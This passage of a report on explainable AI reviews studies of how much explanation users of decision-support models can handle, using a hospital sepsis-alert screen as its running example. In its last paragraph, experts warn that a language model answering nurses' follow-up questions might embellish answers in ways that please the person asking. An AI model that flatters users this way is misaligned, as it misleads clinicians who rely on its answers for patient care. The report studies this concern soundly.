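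The researchers also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited. They excluded nearly all the others for failing practice questions, partly to remove people who were rushing to get paid. This probably also removed some of the people a long explanation would have confused most, so the experiment may understate how much long explanations harm accuracy.

### Two explanations of a game-playing agent

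Developers often combine several kinds of explanation, hoping each will make up for the others' weaknesses. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested a combination on 124 people at Oregon State University who were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple war game. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the points they earn.

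At each of 14 moments in the game, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw its choice. One group got no explanation, and another saw heat maps of the parts of the game that had influenced the agent most. A third group saw bars showing the points the agent expected from each possible attack, divided into six types such as damage to an enemy fort. The last group saw both.

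When everyone described at the end how the agent made its decisions, the people who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. But at three of the 14 moments, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's choice worst and the group with no explanation predicted it best. At one of these moments, people without an explanation used simple reasoning and correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some of those with both explanations tried to use all the information and predicted the wrong target.

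The pattern appeared at three of the 14 moments, which is not strong evidence. If the groups were equally good, chance would produce it at about one of the 14, and Anderson and colleagues picked out the three after seeing the results.

The timings are more convincing. At every moment in the game, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what the maps and the bars each added alone. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though they had eight minutes for most decisions. It seems that fitting the two explanations together took extra time.

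The best amount of explanation also varied during the game. At four moments, people had little need of an explanation, since at least 75% of those without one predicted correctly. At another moment, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only the bars predicted wrongly. The few people who predicted correctly after seeing both the bars and the maps seem to have combined them, so removing the maps because they slowed people down would have taken away information those few needed.

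### Three levels of detail about a grade

More detail can also reduce trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested three levels of openness about an algorithm that adjusted students' grades. The students were taking a Coursera course where participants mark each other's essays. WARC, a marketing information service, reports that there were 103 of them.

The Living Library reports that students at the middle level read a paragraph about how the grading worked, and that those at the highest level also received the raw marks from their fellow students and saw exactly how the algorithm had adjusted them.

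The amount of detail did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected. Students who got a lower grade than expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the paragraph. Also showing them the raw marks and adjustments removed this benefit.

The highest level of openness differed from the middle one in kind as well as amount, because it gave students numbers they could dispute. The result therefore does not clearly show that a medium amount of openness is best, though it is often cited as evidence for that. A student who learns that the algorithm lowered her mark may trust it less because she understands it, not because she has too much information. A researcher could separate these two explanations by giving some students an equally long text about the general procedure instead of their marks.

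The groups were also small. The 103 students were divided between three levels, an average of about 34 each, and only some of those had a disappointing grade. If the algorithm really had treated some of them badly, a fall in trust would not mean that the extra information did harm.

### Dose experiments with professionals

Very few of the people in these experiments did the task for a living. Rezaeian and colleagues tested increasing amounts of detail on 28 clinicians in the US, most of them radiologists. The clinicians judged whether ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They began without help and then used four displays, with ten images for each:

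- the model's diagnosis alone
- the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three possible answers
- the diagnosis and probabilities, with the suspected tumour highlighted
- all of this, with areas of high and low confidence marked in the image

After each display, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales, using two questions based on NASA-TLX. The average rating for the most detailed display was 0.11 points lower than for the diagnosis alone, a difference well within chance. With so few clinicians, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.2. These results don't support the claim Rezaeian and colleagues make in their discussion that the most detailed display increased mental demand.

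Clinicians rated their stress 0.39 points higher with the display that first highlighted the suspected tumour than with the diagnosis alone. But this was the only clear result among six comparisons, and there would be roughly a one in eleven chance of at least one result this strong even if the displays had no effect. The increase was also smaller, at 0.21 points, with the most detailed display, which would be unexpected if the amount of information caused the stress.

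All the clinicians used the displays in the same order, so they were more practised, and perhaps more tired, when they reached the most detailed one. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether detail overloads clinicians.

*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which more explanations helped. Thirty data-science practitioners checked a model's predictions of kidney injury for twelve patients with COVID-19, and the model was wrong about half of them. For each patient, participants saw first one explanation, then two, then four, and said each time whether they thought the model was right.

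When participants saw one explanation, 52% of their answers were correct, little better than guessing, compared with 66% when they saw four. With four, they also gave more definite answers and said "I don't know" less often. But of the 21 participants who commented on possible problems, 15 said that so many explanations could increase cognitive load. If the researchers had relied only on these comments, they might have removed explanations that seemed to be helping.

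Still, the explanations may not have caused all of the improvement. Participants judged each patient three times, so they had longer to think and two chances to change their minds. A group that saw the same single explanation three times would have shown how much this mattered. More explanations also didn't always help. Accuracy fell for one patient when participants went from one explanation to two, and for another when they went from two to four.

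The participants also knew how to read this kind of chart, and their task was to look for errors, with no patient waiting. Baniecki and colleagues suggest repeating the study with physicians.

### Why no general number follows

Counting the lines on a screen doesn't reveal how many items the reader has to keep in mind, which makes it hard to set a rule such as showing no more than five reasons for a score. Such rules usually start from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 claim that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. But as Lage and colleagues note, a single item can be a complex idea made of many parts. An experienced nurse may see a fast pulse, low blood pressure and high lactate as one familiar pattern, while a student sees three separate numbers.

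Items also differ in how long they take to process and how useful they are. In the alien experiments, a new concept took far longer to process than an additional line. In the last apartment experiment, people who saw the fullest screen, with both the coefficients and the red message, corrected the model better than people who saw only the coefficients. A limit on the number of items might have excluded the message.

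The reader's goal also matters. The people who saw everything about the game-playing agent described it better afterwards than the group without explanations, which would be useful in training, but they were slow to predict its next move. Even for the same kind of user, the results are mixed. Kulesza and colleagues, for instance, found that people with the fullest explanations of a recommendation system understood it best.

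### Finding the limit for one task

A hospital can still find a reasonable limit for a particular screen, such as the one a nurse sees when a sepsis alert arrives.

1. **Rank the information.** Put the items in order of priority, using the interviews and any records of what nurses open. Then make several versions of the screen, each adding one item to the version before.
2. **Choose past patients whose outcomes are known.** Include plenty for whom the score was badly wrong, and some unusual cases. In a sample of typical patients, nurses could do well just by agreeing with the score.
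3. **Shuffle the order.** Each nurse can use every version with different patients, provided the order varies from nurse to nurse. One drawback is that a nurse who has seen a warning about missing results may start checking for them on screens without the warning. If this seems likely, give each version to a different group, which takes more nurses.
4. **Copy the time pressure of a real shift.** Without it, overload may appear only as a longer response time.
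5. **Record several measures.** Time and effort show what an item costs. The errors show whether it is worth the cost. Asking nurses to predict the score for a few new patients can help explain a bad result, but it shouldn't decide which version wins.
6. **Decide in advance what counts as worse.** Otherwise it is tempting to look through the results for a measure on which the favourite version did well.

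Suppose 40 nurses each review 24 patients, six with each of four versions, and the score is wrong for half of the patients. The hospital would have 120 judgments of wrong scores for each version. The results below are invented.

| What the screen shows | Average time | Effort rating (0–100) | Wrong scores caught | Correct scores overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 12 seconds | 30 | 35% | 10% |
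| Plus a warning about missing results | 14 seconds | 32 | 60% | 11% |
| Plus the three main reasons | 22 seconds | 41 | 62% | 10% |
| Plus the effect of every other input | 40 seconds | 58 | 47% | 19% |

With 120 judgments for each version, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The warning clearly helps, and it adds only two seconds. The list of every input does harm, because nurses catch fewer wrong scores and seem to overrule more correct ones. The three main reasons add eight seconds and make no measurable difference to the errors. The hospital might leave them out, or keep them because nurses need them when they call a doctor.

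The last column matters because a nurse who rejected every score would catch every wrong one. If the hospital counted only the mistakes nurses caught, an item that made them suspicious of all scores could look like a success.

A useful item can also seem useless if the hospital adds it after another that gives some of the same information. The three reasons might have helped if nurses had not already had the warning, since both can reveal that a blood result is missing. Before dropping an item, the hospital should test the screen with that item in place of another. If the full list of inputs gives poor results, the hospital should also check whether the problem is the list's length or one confusing entry, such as an index that nurses don't know.

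The limit applies only to nurses responding to alerts on this screen. A committee choosing between sepsis scores could probably use the full list of inputs that slowed the nurses down.

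## Choosing what to simplify and what to leave out

If nurses can use only three or four lines of explanation beside a sepsis score, the writer has to leave parts out or replace them with something simpler that is not quite true. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes these losses with two terms from formal logic. Soundness is how far each part of an explanation is true of the model, and completeness is how much of the model's workings the explanation covers.

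Some researchers use "completeness" differently. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) use it to mean how well an explanation carries over to other cases. An explanation that holds for 30 of a hospital's 200 patients is 15% complete by their measure, however fully it describes what the model does with those 30. A hospital that receives a completeness figure from a vendor should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

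### Leaving some inputs out

Suppose that a score starts at 20 for every patient and that eight inputs then move it up or down. For one invented patient, the sum is

$$20 + 12 + 8 - 6 + 4 - 3 + 2 - 1 + 1 = 37$$

The movements come from lactate (+12), heart rate (+8), a normal temperature (−6), white blood cell count (+4), blood pressure (−3), age (+2), oxygen level (−1) and breathing rate (+1). Without their signs, they total 37 points, which equals the score only by coincidence. The screen has room for three of the eight movements.

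| What the nurse sees | Movement covered | Score it implies |
|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs | 37 of 37 points | 37 |
| The three largest movements (+12, +8, −6) | 26 of 37 points | 34 |
| The three largest upward reasons (+12, +8, +4) | 24 of 37 points | 44 |

The three largest movements, whether up or down, give the nurse nearly the right total. The three largest upward reasons cover almost as much movement but imply a score seven points too high. If the hospital's alert threshold is 40, a nurse who saw only the upward reasons would expect an alert and wonder why there wasn't one. The explanation is sound because every line is true, but the choice of lines misleads her. A developer can make this mistake just by heading the list "Why is this score high?"

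The missing downward reason may also affect her decision. Paracetamol lowers a fever, so if the patient has just taken some, a normal temperature is weak evidence against an infection. She could reasonably discount those 6 points, but only if she knows the model counted them.

Adding the line "other five inputs: +3 in total" below the three largest movements fixes most of the problem, because it brings the sum back to 37. The line still hides 11 points of movement that mostly cancel out, but the nurse can see that the three movements are only a selection.

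### Putting a simpler rule in place of the model

A developer could instead explain the alerts with a single rule, such as "the model raises an alert when lactate is above 2". To check the rule, the developer runs it and the model on the same patients and counts how often their results match. Sokol and Flach recommend this kind of comparison for any explanation that comes from a separate, simpler model. In an invented example, the results match in 88 of 100 cases.

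| | Rule predicts an alert | Rule predicts no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 12 | 8 |
| Model raises no alert | 4 | 76 |

The model raises an alert for 20 patients, but 8 of them don't meet the rule that the nurse would read as the explanation. The explanation therefore fails for 40% of alerts, and the nurse is most likely to read it when there is an alert. The rule's 88% agreement with the model is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that never predicted an alert would agree 80% of the time.

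The rule and the model may give the same answer based on different factors. Some of the 12 patients whom both flagged may have high lactate, while the model's alert depends mostly on their heart rate. The rule correctly explains the model's answer in at most 88 cases, and possibly far fewer.

A nurse who knows she has read three of eight reasons can ask for the other five. If she has read a false rule, she probably won't realise there is anything to ask about, unless the rule contradicts the alert in front of her.

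### Four explanations of a music recommender

To test how both kinds of loss affect users, Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and tried it on 17 people aged 19 to 34 with no background in computer science. Each participant named five artists. The program found the 15 people with the most similar taste among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, took 20 more artists from them, and used 100 decision trees to pick songs by those artists. Participants had paper explanations in front of them while they listened to up to eight songs. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it.

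The researchers varied soundness by changing how they explained the program's choice of song. The soundest explanation showed some of the program's 100 decision trees. A less sound one showed one tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with a single question, for example about the song's loudness.

The researchers varied how complete the explanations were by adding information. Everyone received a list of the song features the program could use and saw at least five of the 15 similar listeners. The fullest version showed all 15, the program's certainty about each song, and a flow chart of the whole process. Even this version was incomplete, since the sheet for each song showed only four of the 100 trees.

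The researchers scored participants' mental models by subtracting the number of incorrect statements participants made about the program from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a 0-to-10 scale. They measured effort with three NASA-TLX questions, on mental demand, effort and frustration, and compared it with how worthwhile participants found the time they had spent. For trust, they asked whether the explanations were accurate and included everything important.

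| Explanation | Mental models | Benefit compared with effort | Trust in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Three of the top four scores | Good | Highest |
| Medium on both | Mostly among the lowest | Poor | In between |
| Sound but incomplete | Among the worst | Poor | In between |
| Oversimplified but complete | Second-best average | Best | The three lowest ratings |

The group given medium explanations did badly, though Kulesza and colleagues had expected those to work best and the fullest and truest ones to overwhelm people. People who saw the real trees found them hard and voiced more than twice as many questions and doubts as the others, but those who also had the complete set of sheets seem to have coped.

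Some readers thought the oversimplified explanations were wrong. One participant couldn't understand why the program kept using loudness and nothing else. Participants in this group correctly rated their explanations as inaccurate, but they also unfairly rated them as incomplete. In all four groups, people gave accuracy and completeness nearly the same rating. A false simplification may therefore make readers doubt the true information next to it.

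### How much 17 people can show

The researchers call their study qualitative and report no significance tests. With four or five people in each group, one quick learner can change a group's average. If the explanations made no difference, at least three of the top four scores would still fall in a single group about one time in eight. The trust result is harder to attribute to chance, since the three lowest ratings would all fall in one group only about one time in 30.

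The groups differed in the kind of information they received as well as the amount. Only the two groups with complete explanations had the flow chart, and they had the best mental models. Half of the participants who referred to the flow chart went on to describe the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. The overview it gave may have helped more than the extra listeners or the certainty figures, which only two participants mentioned.

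The study shows that a full explanation doesn't have to overwhelm people without technical training, and that they may notice when an explanation is too simple to be true. It can't establish how large these effects are or whether they would appear among nurses.

This only appears to conflict with the evidence of overload, such as the apartment-price experiments, in which seeing a model's coefficients made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. The music listeners had sessions of up to two hours and had to describe how the program worked, while the people pricing apartments had to notice when the model was wrong.

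### The case for simplicity

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *Explaining by Removing* that an incomplete explanation may be more useful than a fuller one if people understand it properly. They compared 26 methods that estimate an input's influence by removing it and seeing how the output changes. One is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee had introduced, and they acknowledge that users need a lot of effort to interpret its detailed numbers. They cite a study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP charts than simpler explanations, and psychological research in which people were more satisfied with explanations that gave fewer causes.

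To reduce the burden, they suggest that a developer show only a few inputs, name the important ones without giving numbers, or combine related inputs. In the invented score, lactate, heart rate and blood pressure could become "circulation" (+17). Temperature and white cell count could become "signs of infection" (−2), and oxygen level and breathing rate could become "breathing" (0). With age (+2), these four lines account for every input and add up to the correct total of 37.

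Grouping factors can also mislead users. A nurse who reads "signs of infection: −2" would probably assume that the patient had no such signs, even though the patient's white cell count raised the score by 4. A group is safest when its members all raise the score or all lower it.

The evidence on satisfaction is also less clear than Covert and colleagues imply. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that people usually preferred the longer of two explanations, and that what the extra length contained also mattered. They used a program that infers events, such as a coming blizzard or a ship fishing illegally, by applying written rules to reports. They analysed ratings from 111 members of the public and showed the explanations to five people with a defence background.

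The researchers shortened the program's explanations in three ways. First, they removed repeated facts and trivial logical steps. The longest account of the blizzard, for instance, gave each forecast, repeated it as a conclusion, and then listed all the conclusions again. 65% of participants did not think the longer versions contained anything extra that helped. Participants rated the longer versions slightly higher for detail and completeness, but no higher for satisfaction or trustworthiness.

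Removing the rules that connected the facts to the conclusion did more harm. Participants' average rating for completeness was 5.1 out of 7 without the rules and 5.9 with them. One of the defence experts needed the rule for illegal fishing to understand the conclusion, because a ship can meet the definition without catching any fish.

The researchers also tried removing background knowledge, with mixed results. Participants didn't need to read that 35 degrees is more than 25, but some wanted the humidity figure in a warning about asthma during thunderstorms. The experts found such background less useful.

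Blom and colleagues measured what people liked, not whether they made better decisions. Their program also had explicit rules to show, which most machine-learning models lack. Still, the results suggest that a developer should ask what each sentence is for before counting the sentences.

### What people read into an explanation

All the participants in the music study had a complete list of the information about songs that the program used, but each of them assumed at some point that it also used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. People fill gaps in an explanation with guesses, and they may do so even when the explanation is clear and true.

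Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read about models that used up to seven health measurements to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
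- a map of how one person's prediction would change if two of the measurements changed
- a sentence giving a change that would have made the prediction "low risk"
- the model itself, either as a formula with its weights or as a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, one statement about the bar chart was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. This was impossible to infer because the chart showed how much each measurement affected the prediction, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

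| Explanation | Correct about what it stated |
|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Change that would give "low risk" | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that went beyond the explanation. They did best with the sentence about what would change the prediction, but only 39% realised that they couldn't tell, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was right for four. Some may have expected every quiz question to have a definite answer, and a nurse looking at a screen for an answer may expect the same.

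The researchers used models that a person can read so that every explanation would be accurate. False explanations therefore did not cause the mistakes.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had read the explanation correctly. Among people shown the bar chart or the model itself, those who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. There was no reliable difference in confidence with the other two explanations.

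Xuan and colleagues' study suggests that making an explanation easy to understand doesn't stop people from reading too much into it. Their results only partly support their stronger conclusion that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. People overinterpreted the two easy explanations more often than the sentence about what would change the prediction. But in the main statistical comparison, the easy explanations were not reliably worse than the model itself, which people found hard to understand. Participants who understood more of what the explanations stated were also no worse at recognising the gaps. The statements differed between explanations too, so some may have been more tempting than others.

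A nurse who sees only the three inputs that moved the invented score the most could make similar mistakes. She might conclude that lactate is the most important input for every patient, or that the inputs she can't see had no effect. She might also think that a treatment that lowers lactate will make the patient safer, when the list only shows how the model calculated the score.

### Pairing explanations or stating their limits

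One remedy is to add a second explanation that corrects the likely misreading of the first. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose four criteria for choosing it. The second explanation should add something new, offer a broader or narrower view, avoid repeating the first, and share enough with it that the user can connect the two. They express the gain from adding explanation $Y$ to explanation $X$ as

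$$IG(Y,X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of understandable information in $Y$, and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount that the two share. If $Y$ contains five facts and $X$ already gave two of them, the gain is three. There is no fixed way to count the information, however, so the formula works better as a reminder than as a measurement.

Their main example is a model that predicts heart attacks. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol raised a person's predicted risk most, so the person may think they have to lower it to get a better result. A second explanation shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more frequent exercise would also be enough. The second explanation alone might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, which the attribution corrects.

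Even with both explanations, users could make the more serious mistake of thinking they have been shown how to prevent a heart attack, when they have only been shown what would change the model's prediction. Xuan and colleagues themselves confuse the two when they describe the changes as ways for the user to reduce their risk. The child-welfare screeners in Colorado could have been misled in the same way.

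The researchers had not yet tested pairs of explanations with users. A second explanation also takes up space, and it slowed people down in the experiment with the game-playing agent, so pairs may work better in training than during an alert.

An easier option is to state an explanation's limits next to it. Sokol and Flach recommend giving the conditions under which an explanation holds, so that users know how far they can generalise from it. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a note telling a doctor that an explanation applies only to this patient and that glucose may not be the most important factor for others. They doubt that such notes are enough, because an explanation leaves out too much for anyone to list, and users may not know what to do with the warning.

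The first objection is right about a full list but doesn't rule out one well-chosen line. A developer can show a draft to a few nurses and ask them to judge some statements as true, false or impossible to tell. The developer can then write the line to correct the mistake that is most common and could do the most harm. For the sepsis score, the line might be "Lowering one of these readings will not necessarily lower the patient's risk." The developer would have to test separately whether nurses act on it.

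### A ruling on automated credit decisions

Courts have had to decide how far a company may simplify an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the profile behind the refusal.

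An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose much more, including its mathematical formula and the value it had given the customer for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But the agency must still explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex its calculations are. The court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how it used them.

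The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company making this argument must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. A country can't have a general rule that denies people access whenever a trade secret is involved.

In effect, the ruling lets companies give up a good deal of completeness but not soundness. It concerns people affected by decisions that a computer makes on its own, so it gives no rights to a nurse or loan officer who uses a score to make a decision. The judges were also interpreting a law and had no evidence about which explanations people understand. They suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, only 53% of participants correctly understood this kind of explanation.

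### What to cut first

Kulesza and colleagues would make a different choice from the court. They advise developers to make an explanation less sound but keep it complete if users find the full version not worth the effort. This is reasonable for a music recommender, where a false belief may lead to the listener hearing one dull song, but it is riskier at a bedside. Suppose the screen lists a patient's lactate level as the reason for an alert that actually depends on other readings. If the nurse knows of a harmless reason for the high lactate, she may dismiss a correct alert.

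Their results are stronger evidence against leaving out whole kinds of information. The participants with the poorest mental models had no overview of the process, so developers should try to shorten each kind of information before removing any. They should always keep warnings that would change what the user does, such as one about a missing blood result.

With that exception, the following order seems sensible for a decision-support model. It draws on separate studies, and no experiment cited here compared the steps with one another.

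1. Cut repetition and steps that readers can easily supply for themselves. The people who rated explanations of blizzards and illegal fishing hardly missed them.
2. Cut background that these particular users already know. An experienced nurse doesn't need a definition of fever, but a new volunteer might.
3. Cut needless precision. A movement of 12.37 points can become 12, or simply "raised the score most".
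4. Combine the small movements into one line with their total. Keep the largest reason on each side, even if a smaller upward reason would fit the story better.
5. Move the account of the overall procedure off the alert screen. It is the same for every patient, so nurses can read it in training or open it when they want it, which is known as progressive disclosure.
6. Give up soundness last. If a simpler rule really is the only explanation that fits, tell users that it is an approximation and how often it matches the model's alerts. The software should also hide the rule whenever it disagrees with the model about the patient on the screen.

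## Deciding when to show each piece of information

A hospital that removes the general explanation of how a score works from the alert screen still has to decide when nurses will see it. Timing matters for all the other information too. A nurse who is learning about a sepsis score should know which patients the developers fitted it to, but by her fiftieth alert, reading this again only slows her down.

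| When the hospital shows it | What suits this moment | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Purpose, training data, typical mistakes, facts the model doesn't have | Users forget it, or can't relate it to cases they haven't met yet |
| With every recommendation | The output, what to do about it, anything that differs from case to case and affects the decision | Every line costs time at every alert, and people stop reading |
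| Only on request | The full list of inputs, the overall procedure, detailed test results | Users who feel sure don't ask, even when they are wrong |
| Only in unusual cases | Warnings, such as a missing result or a type of patient absent from the training data | The software misses some unusual cases, and users may take the lack of a warning as an all-clear |

### Before the first case

Google's team introduced its prostate cancer assistant to 20 pathologists, who graded biopsies with and without it over eight weeks. Cai and colleagues report that the pathologists read a set of slides before starting and received a short summary every week. The slides covered the training data, the experts who labelled it, and the assistant's strengths and weaknesses compared with those of general pathologists.

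General pathologists sometimes grade a group 1 cancer as the more serious group 2, and the model was better at telling the two apart. The team therefore advised pathologists who were hesitating between the two grades to consider the model's suggestion carefully if it was group 1. The pathologists found this the most useful piece of advice. Unlike an accuracy figure, it showed them when to give the model more weight.

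Seventeen pathologists answered questions afterwards. Nine brought up this advice and eight did not.

| | Correct without the assistant | Correct with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Brought up the advice | 71% | 78% |
| Did not bring it up | 69% | 72% |

The researchers made this comparison only after the study, so it can't show that remembering the advice improved grading. The groups did about equally well without the assistant, which suggests that those who remembered were not simply better pathologists. They may still have paid more attention to the assistant in general.

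Nearly half didn't mention the advice despite weekly reminders, which is more worrying. One pathologist found the material hard to absorb without seeing the assistant in use, and another thought they should have reread it after a couple of weeks. A hospital could address both problems by including practice cases in the training and repeating the main advice after people have used the model for a while.

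Writing the slides also led the team to change the assistant. Pathologists objected much more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms, because they could check and reject a false alarm, but nothing would draw their attention to a missed tumour. The team adjusted the model to miss fewer patches of tumour and collected more examples of tissue that pathologists find hard to judge.

The researchers had to rewrite even their questions for engineers. When they asked another team what information its model used, an engineer answered "images and metadata". They got a more useful answer when they asked what information a doctor would normally consider that the model did not use. The engineer explained that the model had not learned from how a disease progresses over time.

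Cai and colleagues recommend drafting these materials before the model is finished. Their advice comes from one team's account of its own project, with no comparison team, but it is easy to follow. For example, a nurse might read in a draft that a sepsis score will use antibiotic orders and object that these orders reflect the doctor's own suspicions. The developers could then drop that input before fitting the model.

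### When people want an explanation

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied people's reactions to the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. Participants wrote about their own emotional experience, so they could judge the rating themselves. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word by its score.

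Before trying either version, the 74 participants expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 preferred each. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, although NASA-TLX ratings showed no difference in effort. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge wrongly thought it took the whole context into account. Both versions used the same model, which only added up scores for single words.

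In *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (Springer, 2019), a doctoral thesis, Springer examined when the colours helped. He gave 41 people one version each and measured the mismatch $v$ between the program's rating and the writer's own. With $w = 1$ for people who saw coloured words and $w = 0$ for the others, his estimate was

$$\text{perceived accuracy} = 6.99 - 1.74v - 1.41w + 1.06vw$$

| Mismatch with the writer's own rating | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
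|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The colours lowered people's opinion of the program when its overall rating was right, because they exposed odd details. One participant noticed that the program had scored "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled". When the rating was wrong, the colours raised people's opinion, apparently because they could see what the program was trying to do.

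Making users more forgiving of mistakes is a doubtful benefit for a decision-support model. The writers knew their own feelings, so when the program's rating didn't match them, the program was usually wrong, and the explanation made the writers more forgiving of the mistake. A nurse who became more forgiving of a wrong sepsis score might follow it. The writers' lower opinion of a correct rating may have been more reasonable, since a program that ignores the word "not" will make mistakes elsewhere.

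In another experiment, 53 people used the program twice, and it interrupted them three times in each session to show the coloured words. They looked longest and reported the largest gain in understanding the first time. Each extra point of mismatch added about 7% to their viewing time, or 23% for the largest mismatch. Impatience may explain some of the later decline, because people had to close the explanation before they could go on writing.

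Springer concludes that systems should explain themselves early on and when a result violates the user's expectations. Later studies support explaining unexpected results. Participants in Bremen took longer to decide when the model disagreed with them, and HIV clinicians in South Carolina said disagreement would make them look for the reasons.

It is hard to detect when a sepsis score surprises a nurse, because the software has no record of what the nurse expected. Springer's program asked people to rate the mismatch between its output and their expectations, but nurses would find that a nuisance at every alert. The software could instead look for signs of a likely surprise, such as a score that has jumped since the last reading or a high score for a patient with normal vital signs. This would miss many surprises, so nurses would still need a button to request an explanation.

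### Showing a little first

Progressive disclosure means showing a little information first and more on request. It dates back to early office computers such as the Xerox Star, whose designers hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. After interviewing 12 students about the E-meter, Springer and Whittaker suggested presenting explanations in the same way.

Some students thought the program coloured too many words and wanted to see only the most important ones. Another pressed a button to reveal the colours, asked whether pressing it again would show more, and said, "I want bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does." No single screen would have satisfied them all, but if each press reveals one more layer, people who want little can stop early, and those who keep pressing show that they are willing to read more.

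Springer and Whittaker propose first showing users a medical risk score with a short explanation in words. One press would then show the inputs that contributed most, a second would show similar patients and their outcomes, and a third would open a tool for changing a patient's details to see how the score changes. The researchers did not test this sequence.

Part of their reasoning doesn't carry over well to hospitals. They favour simple feedback at the start partly because it hides the system's errors while people form a rough idea of how it works. This does little harm in a program that rates diary entries, but a nurse needs to know about likely errors before she acts, so known limits shouldn't be several presses away. The last two layers would also need care. Child-welfare screeners in Colorado objected to judging a case by similar ones, and a change that lowers a score may not make the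 patient safer.

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested progressive disclosure with 32 participants. Participants read a summary or a detailed account of an AI system's training data, with or without progressive disclosure, and used it to assess the system. The accounts covered topics such as how the developers collected the data and what uses they intended.

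| | Detailed account compared with summary | Progressive disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trust and understanding | Higher | No meaningful effect |
| Perceived fairness | Higher | — |
| Perceived learning | Higher | Higher |
| Cognitive load | Higher | No reliable reduction |

Participants preferred the detailed accounts even though they took more effort. The extra load was not severe, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Progressive disclosure did not reduce this load, which weakens the main argument for using it, but 32 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. It may not have helped because a person who opens every layer reads as much as someone who sees everything at once, and also has to press buttons.

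In the paper's abstract, Anik and Bunt conclude that effective transparency comes from embracing detail. They are more cautious in a workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), where they warn that participants may have felt they understood more than they did (the illusion of explanatory depth). To test real understanding, Anik and Bunt asked participants to list a system's advantages and disadvantages, but they acknowledge that someone can name plausible ones without understanding much. They also saw participants read some parts of the detailed accounts and overlook others.

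The warning deserves more weight than the advice to embrace detail. Trust rose, but nobody had to make a decision with real consequences, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was justified. Summaries sometimes left participants doubtful, which may be the right response to a system they know little about. The results suggest that people will accept long accounts of training data when assessing a system is their whole task, as it is for a hospital committee or a nurse in training.

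### Follow-up questions and user controls

A dialogue lets users choose what information to see next by asking questions, whereas in progressive disclosure the designer chooses. A nurse could type "Why is the score higher than this morning?" and get an answer about the change, without opening a list of everything that affects the score.

For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The staff wanted systems that talk like a colleague and give concrete examples tied to the patient in front of them. The experts valued follow-up questions but warned that a language model might produce answers embellished in ways that please the person asking.

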